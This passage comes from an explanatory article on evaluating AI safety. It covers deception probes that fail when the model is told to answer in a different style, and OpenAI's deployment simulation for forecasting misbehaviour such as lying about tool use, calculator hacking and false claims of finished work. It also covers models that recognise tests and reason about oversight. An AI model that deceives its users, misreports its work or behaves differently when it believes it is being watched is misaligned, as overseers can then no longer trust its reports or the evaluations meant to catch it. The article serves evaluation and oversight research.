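Training on long inputs reduced the share of missed requests to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring short stretch of text missed only 3.0% without training on any long inputs. A version that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens instead missed nothing but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, presumably because a million tokens give it so many chances to make a mistake.

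Style can matter as much as length. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes meant to detect when a model is deceiving someone. Kumar told models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, and trained the probes to tell the two conditions apart. On new examples of the same kind, the probes' AUC was at least 0.998 for every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a formal academic. The average AUC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had learned.

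With four of the styles added to the training data, the average AUC on the other four was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. Most of the larger model's recovery came with a change of layer. This experiment read its activations from a different layer, where a probe without the varied training already had an AUC of 0.921 on the same four test styles, compared with 0.485 at the old layer. Varied training added about 0.06. Its contribution may be slightly larger, since Kumar re-selected the layer as part of the varied training.

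A more basic problem is that the probes seem to detect the instruction to deceive, or an intention to follow it, rather than deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes flagged these examples as reliably as the real lies. Every deceptive example in the training data came from instructing the model to deceive. Kumar leaves open whether the probes would work on a model that deceives someone on its own initiative.

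### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All these studies change the training sample. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to improve the test sample, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
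2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, using a fixed set of instructions to a grading model. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

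A random sample of last month's conversations is much closer to the target than the usual alternative, a heavily biased set of prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them. But it still leaves out some of the target. Williams and colleagues, for example, used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

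Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They also reconstructed what their method would have forecast for earlier versions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts for three releases with the actual rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

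| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate, but the last is too low by a factor of 21. It concerns calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast that this behaviour would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

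The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88, compared with 0.87 from assuming that every rate would stay the same.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation directly with the assumption of no change, scoring each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average (p = 0.66). It scored better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Part of this difference comes from the grouping, because the assumption of no change is always wrong where a large change occurred. Nobody knows before release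 which group a behaviour will fall into.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the selected hard prompts did. Of 13 large changes in disallowed content, it got 12 right (92%), while the hard prompts got 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not rank the models. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. The result for large changes is probably the most useful one for a developer who wants to know whether a release will make something considerably worse.

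The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes. With these corrections, the simulation beat the hard prompts on average (p = 0.047), but they do not treat this as confirming their hypothesis. The forecasts from before the release showed no significant advantage over the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or over assuming no change (p = 0.64).

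The search for new misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The same grading model graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it consistently misses a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the rate measured on real replies will both be too low but still agree. The results therefore show only how well the simulation predicts the model's grades.

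### Old conversations or an imperfect test environment

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own and replayed those too. Write $r(X)$ for the actual rate of some misbehaviour in model $X$, and $r(X\to Y)$ for the rate when $X$ continues conversations that people had with model $Y$. Then

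$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}.$$

The left-hand side is the error of the forecast. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, because it compares two sets of conversations in the same test environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, because it compares the simulation with reality for the same model and its own conversations.

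Suppose the forecast is 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the actual rate is 30. The old conversations then made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2, and the environment made it too low by a further factor of 2.5, for a total error of a factor of 3. The two errors can also cancel. If the replay had given 5 and the actual rate had been 10, the old conversations would have made the forecast too high by a factor of 2 and the environment would have made it too low by the same factor, so the forecast would have been right.

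The largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a test environment even though they can't obtain next month's conversations. The result may also reflect how similar the GPT-5 models were to one another, which gave users little reason to change their habits.

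Using more recent conversations might reduce the other error. For a typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although product changes during that time may explain some of the variation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a more accurate simulated environment. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay that model's conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. To forecast changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the environment halves every rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison would fail if the environment affected the two models differently, for example because the new one used tools more often. OpenAI forecast that violations would be about as common as before on average, with disallowed sexual content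 rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

The figure of 1.2 covers only the error from the environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real conversations, because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime.

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the response to each command. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using a coding agent. A judging model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after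 the simulator was given access to the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services.

That is a large improvement, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and fooling a judge is easier than getting the rates of misbehaviour right. Replaying GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 gave rates similar to the real ones, which is a more relevant result.

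### A public sample in place of private conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. WildChat is therefore an old convenience sample of chatbot use.

Williams and colleagues ran the same simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. Because the models and graders were unchanged, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of an unrepresentative test sample. The WildChat results correctly indicated the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

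*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found a correlation of 0.65 between misbehaviour rates on WildChat and actual rates. When the models were ranked separately for each kind of misbehaviour, the average rank correlation with the actual order was 0.57. The second figure is more informative because differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour can't inflate it.

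WildChat did worst on six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample mostly lacks the conditions for such failures. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these behaviours were about 37 times as large as on the others. That figure is hard to interpret because the six make up most of the eight behaviours they class as misalignment, yet the average error over all eight was a factor of only 3.6. The two figures must come from different calculations.

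Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on those eight behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning before it contained doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies, and compared the ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97. This may be because everyday conversations provide some evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as agreeing to too much or inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation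 is right, but the second seems at least as likely, since newer models tend to be better at many things at once.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A scanner produces the same image whether or not anyone is evaluating it, but a language model can sometimes tell a test from real use and act differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations that it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those that it takes to be tests. If it takes 90% of the test prompts to be tests, the measured rate will be

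$$0.9\times0.5\%+0.1\times2\%=0.65\%,$$

which is about a third of the rate in real use, even if the prompts cover exactly the right topics.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about how it would be monitored or judged.

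| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoned that it was an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100.0% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.0% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.0% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

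The model recognised nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In the simulation, it flagged possible tests about as often as in real use, where most false alarms came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on it. For example, a model that recognises a mathematics competition has no obvious reason to answer differently. The last two columns are more relevant to how a model behaves, and they show a very large gap between alignment tests and real use. The monitors also rated reasoning about being tested as having more influence on the model's decisions in alignment tests than in the simulation. But Williams and colleagues did not measure how much this reasoning changed the rates of misbehaviour, so the size of the resulting error is unknown.

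### New uses and rare failures

Replaying old conversations tests a model only on what people have already asked. If a new model comes with a new tool, none of the old conversations involve that tool. Reweighting the conversations can't fix this, just as it couldn't for the hospital that treated only adults. Forecasts from the replay therefore apply to the old mix of conversations. World events, new products and changes of season can all alter that mix. The model itself can too, since people who find that it is good at legal documents will bring it more of them.

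Users also react within a conversation. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show what happens if that reply leads someone to push further or trust the model too much. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That finding may apply less to behaviours that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, than to the ones they tracked.

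Rare failures need a different approach altogether. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of finding a failure that happens once in ten million. The same failure would occur about 100 times in a service that handles a billion conversations. OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial testing to look for them.

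Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could include more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct the estimated rate for how they were chosen. This is importance weighting again, but the experimenters know the selection rule exactly because they wrote it. It would let them measure rare failures with fewer conversations, provided that the old conversations contain the situations that cause those failures.
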